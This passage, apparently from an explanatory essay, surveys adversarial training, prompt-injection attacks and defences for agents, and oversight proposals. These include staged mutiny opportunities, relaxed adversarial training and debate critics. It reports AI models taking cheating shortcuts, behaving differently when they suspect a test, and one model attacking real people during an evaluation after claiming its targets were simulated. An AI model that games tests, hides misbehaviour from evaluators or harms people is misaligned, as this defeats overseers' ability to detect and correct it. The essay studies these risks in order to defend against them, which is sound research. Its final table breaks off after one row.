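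Training that adversary took about a quarter as much computing power as training the final system, including KataGo's original training. Within the loop of attack and repair, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as repairing the weaknesses they exposed. Because the system had too few new attacks to learn from, Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to find a variety of attacks, so that it can train on many more than nine.

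### Why the repairs did not carry over

Every adversary in the loop won by capturing a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the adversary's stones inside them. The last adversary tended to form a very small group inside the ring. The newcomer made long, thin rings and left many of its stones one move from capture. These differences would hardly matter to a human player, because the defence in each case is to notice that the ring is nearly surrounded and save it.

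The repaired systems seem to have learned what particular dangerous rings looked like without learning this general rule. A lack of relevant examples does not explain this well, because their training had included large numbers of games whose outcome depended on exactly this point.

KataGo's developer suspected that the weakness came from its convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods of points. Such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that method might fail when the group forms a large loop. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points directly. It was weaker than KataGo, but they estimated that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. A cyclic adversary retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536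 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

So the convolutional design can't be the whole cause, and the researchers also suspect self-play. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side ever exploits it. The researchers suggest, but did not test, training methods that maintain many different strategies or come closer to a Nash equilibrium.

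Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later got better results by combining the two kinds of network. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, they alternated convolutional layers with transformer layers and tested the network on 24 recorded games involving the original cyclic adversary. Their measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70.44% with a purely convolutional network to 23.91%. Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, so the improvement cannot be due to a change in self-play.

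This is evidence that design matters, at least in combination with other choices. But recorded games test only the known attack. KataGo's developer had already done better than this against the original adversary, yet retrained adversaries still beat the repaired program.

### How quickly the costs of attack and defence grow

The Go experiments measured how much compute an attack took at a few points. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) looked for a trend that might predict whether the attacker or the defender wins as both use more compute. It mostly tested language models that sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email, because a computer can then check whether an attack has succeeded. The models came from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and ranged from about 8 million to 14 billion weights.

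The main attack added ten tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a text and kept changing them until the model misclassified it. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers generated 200 successful or attempted attacks on the current model, added them to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

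An attacker could still raise the success rate by letting the search run longer. The researchers therefore asked how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how this amount grows as the developer spends more on adversarial training. They plotted the two amounts on logarithmic scales, where each doubling takes up the same distance. If *D* is the computing power spent on defence and *A* is the amount needed for the attack, a straight line on such a plot means that

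*A* = *kD*^*s*,

where *s* is the slope of the line and *k* sets its height.

If the slope is 1, an attacker must double their spending each time the developer doubles spending on defence, in order to succeed as often as before. A slope above 1 favours the defender. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker needs to spend only 1.41 times as much after each doubling. After ten doublings, the developer is spending 1,024 times the original amount, while the attacker needs to spend only 32 times as much as at the start.

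The researchers plotted this comparison for Pythia models on the spam task. Every model had a slope below 1, which means that if both sides double their compute, the attacker succeeds more often. The slopes were even less favourable to the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Larger models did better for a different reason. Their slopes were still below 1, but their lines lay higher on the plot, meaning that *k* was larger and an attack took more resources for a given amount of defence. If the slope is again 0.5 and both sides' resources are measured in the same units, a *k* of 10 means that an attack takes more than the defence until the developer has used 100 units. If a larger model raises *k* to 100, that point moves to 10,000 units. The developer's advantage still runs out eventually, but perhaps only beyond the amount of defence that matters in practice.

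Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could have the advantage in the long run if larger models continue to shift the lines in this way. Some of the shift may come from the compute needed to run a larger model, since the attacker has to run it for every attempt. That would still be a real obstacle to an attacker. However, the conclusion extrapolates a long way from a single task and models with at most about 12 billion weights.

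Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness.

The study also tested how well a repair carries over to an attack that people would consider similar. The researchers moved the added tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their new robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack. As in Go, a small change to the attack could undo much of the repair.

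Later methods have considerably reduced the success rate of attacks on chatbots, but not to zero. The adversary trained by Paulus and colleagues succeeded on 55.6% of harmful test requests against the original Qwen model and on 11.3% against the system trained with that adversary.

### Repairs to AI agents and robots

AI agents that browse the web or handle email are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hidden instructions for the agent to follow. OpenAI trains GPT-Red to plant instructions of this kind. They can do much more harm than a misclassified email, since an agent may be able to send messages or change files.

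One common defence is a detector, a model that checks whatever the agent reads for malicious instructions. Its developer could train it on the attacks an adversary has found, as Redwood did with its classifier. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates attacks tailored to each defence, acknowledges that this would make a detector more robust to varied wording. But the adversary can then run the same search against the improved detector. *AutoDojo* expresses doubt that any defence based on the content of a text can withstand an attacker who always sees the defence before choosing an attack.

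Moving last is less of an advantage when each move takes a lot of work. The newcomer in the Go experiment also moved last, and it had almost no success at 4,096 visits. *AutoDojo* treats one success as enough to show that a realistic attacker can defeat a defence. That standard is sensible when a single hidden instruction could cause a disaster. For less serious failures, a developer would also want to know how long the attacker had to search and whether the same attack would work again the next day.

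A repair can also create a new target for the attacker. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and repaired the software of two simulated robots, a car and a humanoid, over eight generations. The car had to drive 60 metres along a clear road, and the humanoid had to walk three metres on flat ground. In each generation, five attackers faced one shared defender, and each agent had 40 minutes per session for the car or 60 for the humanoid.

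Some repairs worked, but other attacks kept breaking the defence. In the fifth and sixth generations of the humanoid experiment, the attackers began to target the newly added defences. In Redwood's experience, by contrast, most attacks on the final classifier also worked on earlier ones. Retraining a classifier changes its weights but leaves its task the same, while a coding agent that repairs a robot may add a new component, which can have its own faults.

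The experiment was small, with one run for each robot. For the humanoid, the researchers also ran each attack without any defence and excluded those that did not disrupt the robot, so that the defender would not get credit for surviving attacks that would have failed anyway.

CaMeL and ROPE, the defences that did best in *AutoDojo*, restrict where an agent may get the information it passes to its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send email only to addresses that its user had supplied. A hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger would then fail however it was worded, so the developer would not have to find and block each version.

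Such a rule comes closer than retraining has to preventing every attack, but only for the failures it covers. An agent that obeyed it perfectly could still repeat a false claim from a web page to its user. The rule may also interfere with legitimate work, as when a user asks the agent to reply to whichever address appears on an invoice.

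## Failures that an adversary cannot stage

The attacks that beat KataGo were all games that an adversary could play, so more training could in principle have uncovered more of them. Other failures stay hidden however long the adversary searches, because it cannot produce the inputs that trigger them.

### Two messages with the same digest

Christiano's example uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a message of any length into a short string of bits called a digest. There are 2^256 possible 256-bit digests and far more possible messages, which means that many pairs of messages must share a digest. For a well-designed hash function, nobody knows a much better way to find such a pair than to compute digests until two match, which takes about 2^128 attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take about ten trillion years, but checking a pair requires computing only two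 digests.

Suppose a system behaves well until it sees two different messages with the same digest, and then fails catastrophically. The system can easily recognise such a pair, but no adversary can find one to show it. The exhaustive search in Christiano's hardening procedure would include these pairs, but a trained adversary could fail a billion times in a row without ever trying one.

If nobody can find such a pair, the system probably won't encounter one in the outside world either, and the flaw does no harm. The flaw becomes dangerous if somebody finds a shortcut after the overseer has finished testing. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives the example of a system that fails when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At the time, an adversary could not have written such a proof or even shown that one existed. A system with that flaw could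 pass every test and then fail once somebody found a proof.

Christiano expects the world to produce many kinds of failure that an adversary never finds, because the world is far more complex than any training procedure. In 2018 he imagined that finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds, so the 25th would take about a year and the 35th about a thousand years.

### A mutiny that could succeed

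Ordinary training gives a system no particular reason to react to matching digests, but it is easier to see why a system might react to an opportunity to mutiny. Christiano considers a system that would mutiny if it could succeed, and that otherwise behaves well because a failed attempt would only get it retrained. To catch it, an adversary has to stage an opportunity that the system believes is real, for example by giving it what look like the passwords to its overseer's servers.

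Suppose the overseer's adversary stages 999 opportunities for every real one. If the system cannot tell them apart, each has a 0.1% chance of being real, and a system that acts on them will almost certainly expose itself in a test first. But if some small detail is present in every real opportunity and in only one of the 999 staged ones, an opportunity with that detail has a 50% chance of being real. The adversary therefore has to get every detail right, because the system can use a single mistake to identify staged opportunities.

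An AI system that suspects that every opportunity to misbehave is a test may behave well for as long as it stays suspicious. This protects the overseer for a while, but it produces no transcripts of bad behavior to train on, and the system looks exactly like one that would never turn against its overseer.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

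A model's remarks can be a poor guide to whether it took a test for a real situation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in earlier tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore used tools that read a model's internal activity, and counted a transcript only if the tools linked the model's suspicion of being tested to something it did. As cheema points out, this still doesn't show an overseer whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

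### What suspicion changes

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only when watched. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and the results shifted in opposite directions depending on whether that description was correct.

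A small experiment on cheating fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The sentence disclosed what the test measured as well as that it was a test, so the result is compatible with the one from OpenAI. The comparison covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but it suggests that an adversary's attack success rate could fall sharply because a model has inferred the purpose of the test.

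A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the incident. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. An adversary that provokes a mutiny has therefore learned something even if the system says it was only playing along, though the system's good behaviour becomes hard to interpret.

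### Christiano's reasons for hope

Christiano wrote in 2018 that the difficulty of preventing rare disasters was one of the most likely reasons his whole approach to alignment might prove impossible. He still thought an adversary could stage enough of the dangerous cases, mainly because it could be smarter than the system it was testing. He attributed part of the earlier pessimism to people imagining a system much smarter than its overseer.

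He hoped to get a smarter adversary through amplification. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the basic step as a person answering a question with access to a model. The person can split a hard question into parts and put each to the model, and a new model can then learn to imitate the combined result. This assumes that hard questions can be split up this way and that the assisted person stays ahead as the system improves. A smarter adversary should be better at inventing a convincing set of passwords, but would be little better at finding two messages with the same digest.

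Christiano also limits what the adversary has to find to malign failures, in which the system remains competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it encounters something new that it can't handle. He thinks eliminating every benign failure is neither necessary nor possible, so a system that produces nonsense when it sees matching digests might be tolerable, but one that starts a mutiny would not be.

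This assumes that an overseer can tell the two kinds apart, but Christiano describes a case where that is difficult. Suppose a system predicts what people want and then searches for the plan that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, an honest error makes a capable planner work against people's real preferences. He hopes that training systems to accept correction, rather than to find the best plan, will make the two kinds easier to distinguish, but he calls this "highly speculative".

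### Blurring what the system sees

If an adversary cannot imitate reality closely enough, Christiano suggests that the overseer distort the system's observations, both in tests and in use, so that the adversary only has to fake the distorted version. For example, a self-driving car might be able to recognise a simulated street by the texture of the road surface. If the car always receives slightly blurred images, the adversary no longer has to reproduce that texture.

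Two additional models can learn how much to blur observations. A filter removes detail from every observation, and a recogniser classifies what remains as real or staged. Training rewards the filter for making the recogniser fail while keeping the information the system needs to do its job. Once the recogniser does no better than chance, it can no longer find any sign of staging. The system might still find one, so the recogniser has to be at least as good at detecting staging as the system is.

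A filter could even keep the matching digests from triggering the system, by slightly rewording every message. Two messages that had shared a digest would almost certainly stop sharing one, so the trigger would never reach the system. But the system could not then be trusted with a contract or a computer program, where the exact wording matters. Similarly, blurring a car's camera images might hide a child at the far end of the street.

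Even a perfect filter would not prove that the system is safe. It would only make test results representative of use, and Hubinger calculates what that is worth. Suppose the overseer begins by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely. After *k* good episodes in a row, the chance that the next one is also good is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). To find the chance that *m* episodes of use all go well after *n* good tests, multiply these fractions together:

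(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The chance of at least one failure is therefore *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). After a million good tests, it is about 0.1% for a thousand episodes of use and 50% for a million. If people could recover from one failure, so that only a second would be disastrous, the risk over a thousand episodes would fall to about one in a million. An adversary can improve these odds by choosing dangerous situations, as it did with the simulated humanoid, but it can choose only from situations it can stage.

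### Describing a situation instead of showing it

The system could also work from an abstract description instead of the raw input. The car's decision-making model might receive the sentence "a child has run out from behind a parked van, twelve metres ahead" rather than video. Writing that sentence is much easier than producing convincing film of the scene. An adversary could also write "these two messages have the same digest" without having found such a pair, and a system that never sees the messages could not check the claim.

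A component still has to turn the real scene into a sentence. If it misses the child, the decision-making model has no chance to brake, and because it reads raw input, it could have hidden triggers of its own. The overseer has moved part of the problem to a narrower task, which may be easier to test. The description also has to include everything a good decision depends on, and in an unfamiliar situation people may not know in advance what that is.

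### Access to the system's internals

The adversary could also use tools that make the system's internal activity readable. Christiano suggests that these tools could show it which situations to try. They could even let it win without staging a disaster, if it got the system to think in a way that would lead to disaster in another situation. A system that began to plan a mutiny and then abandoned the plan as too risky would lose, even though it had done nothing wrong.

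He argues that such tools could work because a malign failure takes intelligence, and training develops a part of the model only if that part does something useful on the training data. The abilities that a mutiny would draw on must therefore be active in ordinary episodes, and in some sense the system must already be checking whether it has an opportunity to mutiny. An overseer could look for that check in ordinary transcripts without having to guess what the opportunity would be.

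Christiano compares this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens remove everyone who refuses, and after a few generations the survivors solve every problem they receive. Behavioural tests would suggest that they always will. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance of escape.

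Shah initially took the argument to assume that a system cannot behave intelligently in situations unlike its training, which he was not confident about. Christiano replied that he was claiming only that the intelligent parts must do something during training, and that they may also work elsewhere. Shah accepted the clarification. In practice, though, the same planning ability serves both honest work and a mutiny, so finding it active in training doesn't show what else the system would use it for.

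An adversary could also set some of the system's internal activity directly, for instance by switching on whatever signal normally means "these digests match." It would then need neither the messages nor a description of them. But an adversary with enough control can make any system do anything, so the overseer would have to restrict the adversary to internal states that some real input could cause. Deciding which states those are may be as hard as finding the input.

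### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger's post develops a suggestion by Christiano that also does not require the adversary to produce an input. The adversary instead describes a class of inputs, such as "two messages with the same digest", on which the system would behave unacceptably. The post calls this description a pseudo-input. Training penalises the system according to how likely the unacceptable behaviour is. Unacceptable behaviour here does not include honest mistakes or failing to do anything useful.

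Christiano set two conditions for the descriptions. It must remain easy enough for a system to behave acceptably on all of them, and it must be easy for the adversary to find one on which a bad system fails. Allowing broader descriptions makes the second condition easier to meet but the first harder. For example, no system can behave acceptably if the adversary may describe "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone", because the description itself stipulates the failure. But if the adversary may use only very specific descriptions, it must again construct the inputs.

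Hubinger deals with this by taking into account how often each class would occur. Let α be the class that the adversary describes and *x* an input from real use. The penalty is

*L* = *P*(*x* belongs to α) × *P*(the system behaves unacceptably on *x*, given that *x* belongs to α).

A person assisted by the system estimates both probabilities. Suppose the adversary describes emails that appear to offer control of the overseer's servers. If the person expects one input in 10,000 to fit this description, and thinks there is a 2% chance that the system would misuse the offer, the penalty is 0.0001 × 0.02, or two in a million. Over ten million inputs, that would mean about 20 disasters. If retraining cut the 2% to 0.01%, the penalty would fall to one in a hundred million. For matching digests, the person might put the probability of such an input at one in a trillion, so the penalty would be tiny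 even if the system were almost certain to fail.

Multiplying the two factors gives the probability that an input belongs to the class and the system misbehaves on it, which can never exceed the overall probability of misbehaviour. Hubinger acknowledges that someone with perfect estimates could therefore skip the adversary and estimate the overall probability directly. The adversary is useful because real estimates are poor. Someone who guessed an overall risk of one in ten million would have to raise that guess after learning about the emails, which alone contribute twenty times as much.

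The system the person consults may be the one that needs correcting. Hubinger would check it with an earlier version that people already trust. If that version can reliably judge the next thousand versions, it can find where unacceptable behaviour first appeared in about ten checks, by repeatedly halving the range. Training then restarts from just before that point. This works only if the trusted version makes its checks before the system becomes able to deceive it.

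### The need to read models

The second probability in the penalty is the hardest number to estimate. It concerns a class of inputs that nobody can produce, so the person can't run the system on them and has to work out from its internals what it would do. Hubinger's standard for this is that the assisted person must know more about the system than the system knows about itself.

If the person can't tell what the system would do, the estimated risk stays high and the system fails the check. A bad system therefore has to convince the person that it is safe, which should be difficult if the system is hard to read. But a good system that is hard to read fails too. The method needs a system that is capable enough to be worth using and readable enough for someone to verify its safety. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition and thinks the approach has little chance if models can't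 be made that readable.

Hubinger's later overview includes relaxed adversarial training in five of its eleven proposals, but he also says that a deceptive system might hide its deception from a stronger overseer. Whether the overseer or the system has the advantage probably depends on the interpretability tools available.

Putting the penalty into training also risks teaching the system to look acceptable to those tools without becoming acceptable. Hubinger answers that the check only has to work before the system becomes deceptive. Until then, the system isn't trying to fool the check, and the designers face the more ordinary problem of a model that fits its training signal too closely. To make this easier, the check could look for a simple property that rules out deception, such as choosing answers without regard to their later consequences. Whether a highly capable system can have such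 a property and remain useful is an open question.

Christiano warned in 2018 that if overseers use readable internals to find failures and train them away over many generations, they may remove only the failures they can understand. Suppose 100 candidate systems would mutiny, and the overseers' tools can detect the plan in 90 of them. If each round of selection removes 90% of the detectable systems and none of the others, about one detectable system and ten undetectable ones remain after two rounds. The tools would then raise very few alarms, even though they would miss about ten of the eleven remaining mutinous systems.

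Christiano would therefore train against such discoveries only with "a great deal of faith" in the methods. An overseer who felt at all unsure should treat a potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project. That advice is hard to combine with adversarial training, where finding a failure is supposed to be routine and lead to another round of repair.

### Knowing that the search was complete

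In reply to Christiano, Shah granted that an adversary with enough additional information might find every way a system could fail, but he doubted that anyone could know it had found them all. Staging more situations or improving the tools might reduce the number of hidden failures, but the overseer would still lack a strong argument that none remained.

Christiano's other hope was verification, a mathematical proof that no input makes the system behave badly. Such a proof would cover matching digests without anyone finding a pair. But proving anything about a large neural network is extremely difficult, and someone must first define "behaves badly" precisely enough for a proof. Christiano suggested using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition and proving that a faster system never does anything the slow model would reject.

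Shah thought this might work in theory but would take a great deal of computation, because he expected a proof to require many more calls to the slow model than training does. He expected this gap to grow as the environment became more complex. Christiano answered that the added computation might be modest if the property was easy to satisfy and the system's main task was hard. For example, a rule that even an untrained model obeys might take little additional effort to preserve. Shah agreed that the computation required would not always be prohibitive, but he still saw no reason to expect a guarantee for the worst case.

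## Whether a critic's objections help the judge and the system

The argument's third premise is that the judge recognises a failure when the second agent shows it one. Judges often fail to do this without help, like the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and a critic's objections should help them. The fourth premise is that correction removes the failure, and objections might help here too, by helping the system write a better answer.

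### Critics for human judges

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise short summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They then asked people to list as many faults in the summaries as they could find. Readers who saw up to eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more faults than those who saw none.

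To test whether people were accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers had writers hide a flaw in some of the summaries. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for readers who worked alone, so the help barely lowered the quality of the criticism.

Two years later, OpenAI tried a critic on more realistic work, training a model called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then ranked several critiques of it. Because they had written the bugs, they could easily see which critiques had caught them. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because the rankings were less consistent when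 nobody knew what a good critique should mention.

On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also more false ones, and the researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a system. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

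In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases lowered the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a persuasive false objection could also have lowered a rating.

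McAleese and colleagues did not train a system on the improved judgments. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better system, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent errors into the ratings.

### A weaker judge and a stronger proposer

Earlier experiments with model judges gave mixed results. Critics and debaters helped most when the researchers hid a text from the judge, perhaps because they could quote the text and so supply evidence the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines whether a critic still helps when the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

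The experiments used 976 programming problems, for which hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 collection. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of how a grid of coloured squares changes, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

The proposer wrote an answer, and the critic, a second copy of the same model, said whether it agreed. Both then wrote speeches in two simultaneous rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and no critic replies. They did not train any of the models. They told the critic that it would win by agreeing with a correct answer, so it had less reason than Christiano's team B to attack good work.

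Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. Suppose the judge endorses *a* correct answers and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* correct answers and *d* wrong ones. Its F1 score is then 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*) for correct answers and 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*) for wrong ones.

Macro-F1 penalises a judge that endorses every answer. If 800 of 1,000 answers are correct, such a judge is right 80% of the time, but its F1 score for wrong answers is zero and its macro-F1 is 0.44. A judge that endorses 760 of the correct answers and rejects 120 of the wrong ones is right 88% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.80.

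The table shows how much macro-F1 rose, in hundredths, when a critic took part. The numbers ending in B give the models' sizes in billions of weights.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
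| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The first figure is probably too high, because the instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own tests seem to have made the Qwen judge worse at consultancy. With simpler instructions, its consultancy score rose, its debate score barely changed, and the critic's contribution fell to 7.3 points.

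More text from the proposer's side did not have the same effect. When Elasky and colleagues had two independent consultants each defend its own answer on code, the larger Qwen judge's score did not change significantly and the smaller one's fell by 5.6 points.

### Which mistakes the critic prevented

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one. The next table gives each error as a percentage of all verdicts, for the three judges that the critic helped. "Answer only" means the judge saw the proposed answer and no arguments.

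| Judge | Wrong endorsed: answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Correct rejected: answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Compared with consultancy, the critic mainly reduced how often judges endorsed wrong answers. If the verdicts become rewards, this mistake is more harmful than rejecting correct answers, because it teaches the system that faulty work is acceptable. For the larger Qwen judge, the share of endorsed answers that were wrong fell from about 19% to 11%.

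On the puzzles, part of this benefit came from the critic offsetting errors that the proposer's explanations had caused. After reading those explanations, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 rejected far fewer correct answers but endorsed more wrong ones. With a critic, Opus 4.5 still endorsed slightly more wrong answers than when it saw no arguments. Its overall improvement on that baseline came from accepting correct answers it would otherwise have rejected.

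### When a judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the successful pairings from the others. The first was that the critic classified answers better than the judge did from the answer alone. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the pairing with Qwen3-4B it was only 0.7 points better.

In all five pairings, the proposer's model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but this was not enough. These models solved 60 to 74% of the problems and classified 76 to 91% of the proposed answers correctly.

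The second condition was that the judge checked the critic's claims. A Claude Opus model read samples of the transcripts and recorded whether the judge did any checking of its own before reaching a correct verdict. In the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the rate was 61–67% without a critic and 25–53% with one. No human had yet verified these labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large for modest labelling errors to explain.

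One programming problem shows how an objection can help the judge. The program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total for *n* points is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the other points connect directly to the root. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge reran the problem's own examples and a trivial case, found nothing wrong and endorsed the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge made up a test with three points, for which the total must be at least 5, and saw that the program accepted an impossible total.

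In a gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge replied with a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge endorsed the program with a stated confidence of 99%.

Critics also made mistakes, more often by missing a fault than by inventing one. They wrongly objected to a correct answer in at most 1.7% of puzzle debates and in 3.0 to 10.7% of code debates. A false objection to a puzzle answer is hard to defend because the judge can check the claimed rule against several examples. False objections to code typically arose when critics made an error while working through a correct program by hand. A judge that does not run the program may easily overlook such an error.

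The first condition nearly restates the result. In the successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's opening ended within three points of the critic's score, so their gain roughly equaled the critic's initial lead over them. The condition is still useful because an overseer can measure that lead before setting up any debates. But measuring it requires a sample of answers whose correctness is already known, which may not exist for tasks that people cannot check.

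The critic helps less when the judge is better. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while the debate score stayed at about 0.84. The critic's contribution therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler instructions, it was 1.9 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This suggests that debate adds little when an overseer has a trusted judge as capable as the critic, though an overseer of the most capable systems may not have such a judge.

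The researchers caution that their explanation is only a hypothesis, since it rests on five pairings. The two conditions also failed in the same pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairings used the more capable models, and general capability may account for some of the difference. The researchers also didn't test tasks without a definite right answer, such as planning an experiment, where they hope critics will eventually be useful.

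Even programming tests can be wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same group, on the BigCodeBench collection, debate appeared to make judges endorse far more wrong programs. The researchers attributed this to faults in the collection. One task asked for a date range including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but its test accepted only nine. A judge that accepted a program with ten entries therefore counted as mistaken. The researchers' automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

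### Rebuttals

In the three successful pairings, removing every speech after the critic's opening made no measurable difference to the judge's score. The judge reached the same verdict with the full and shortened debates on 94 to 99% of problems. With Qwen3-4B as judge, rebuttals changed more verdicts, turning 104 rejections into endorsements and 28 endorsements into rejections, but they did not improve the judge's score.

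These results suggest that an overseer who only wants a verdict could usually skip the rebuttal rounds in Christiano's proposal and ask for a single critique. However, Christiano's team A may also repair its plan in reply, while the proposer in this experiment had to defend its first answer, so the experiment did not measure the value of a repair.

Rebuttals might also matter more in training, where a critic that expects a reply could learn to avoid objections that a proposer can easily refute. The untrained critics did not always respond well to correction. One skipped a step while tracing a correct program, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the mistake.

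### Training a critic on the revised answer

A critic can also help the system directly by commenting on a draft that the system then revises, as in WaltzRL. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a critic when the revised answer is correct produces critics that are poor at telling good drafts from bad ones.

Researchers tried several rewards for the critic on school mathematics problems, keeping the system fixed while the critic learned. Rewarding a correct revised answer made the critic too cautious. It spoiled fewer correct drafts but did not correct many wrong ones. Rewarding the improvement over the draft had the same effect. This is unsurprising because the critic cannot change the draft's score, so subtracting it leaves the ranking of possible critiques unchanged. The researchers then gave 1 point for correcting a wrong draft and only 0.2 for preserving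 a correct one. This critic corrected more drafts but still spoiled too many correct ones.

A hypothetical example shows why this can happen. Suppose 66% of drafts are correct, and an objection leads the system to correct 20% of wrong drafts and introduce errors into 15% of correct ones.

| Critic's habit | Correct after revision | Reward for a correct revision | Reward favouring corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
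| Approves every draft | 66.0% | 0.66 | 0.13 |
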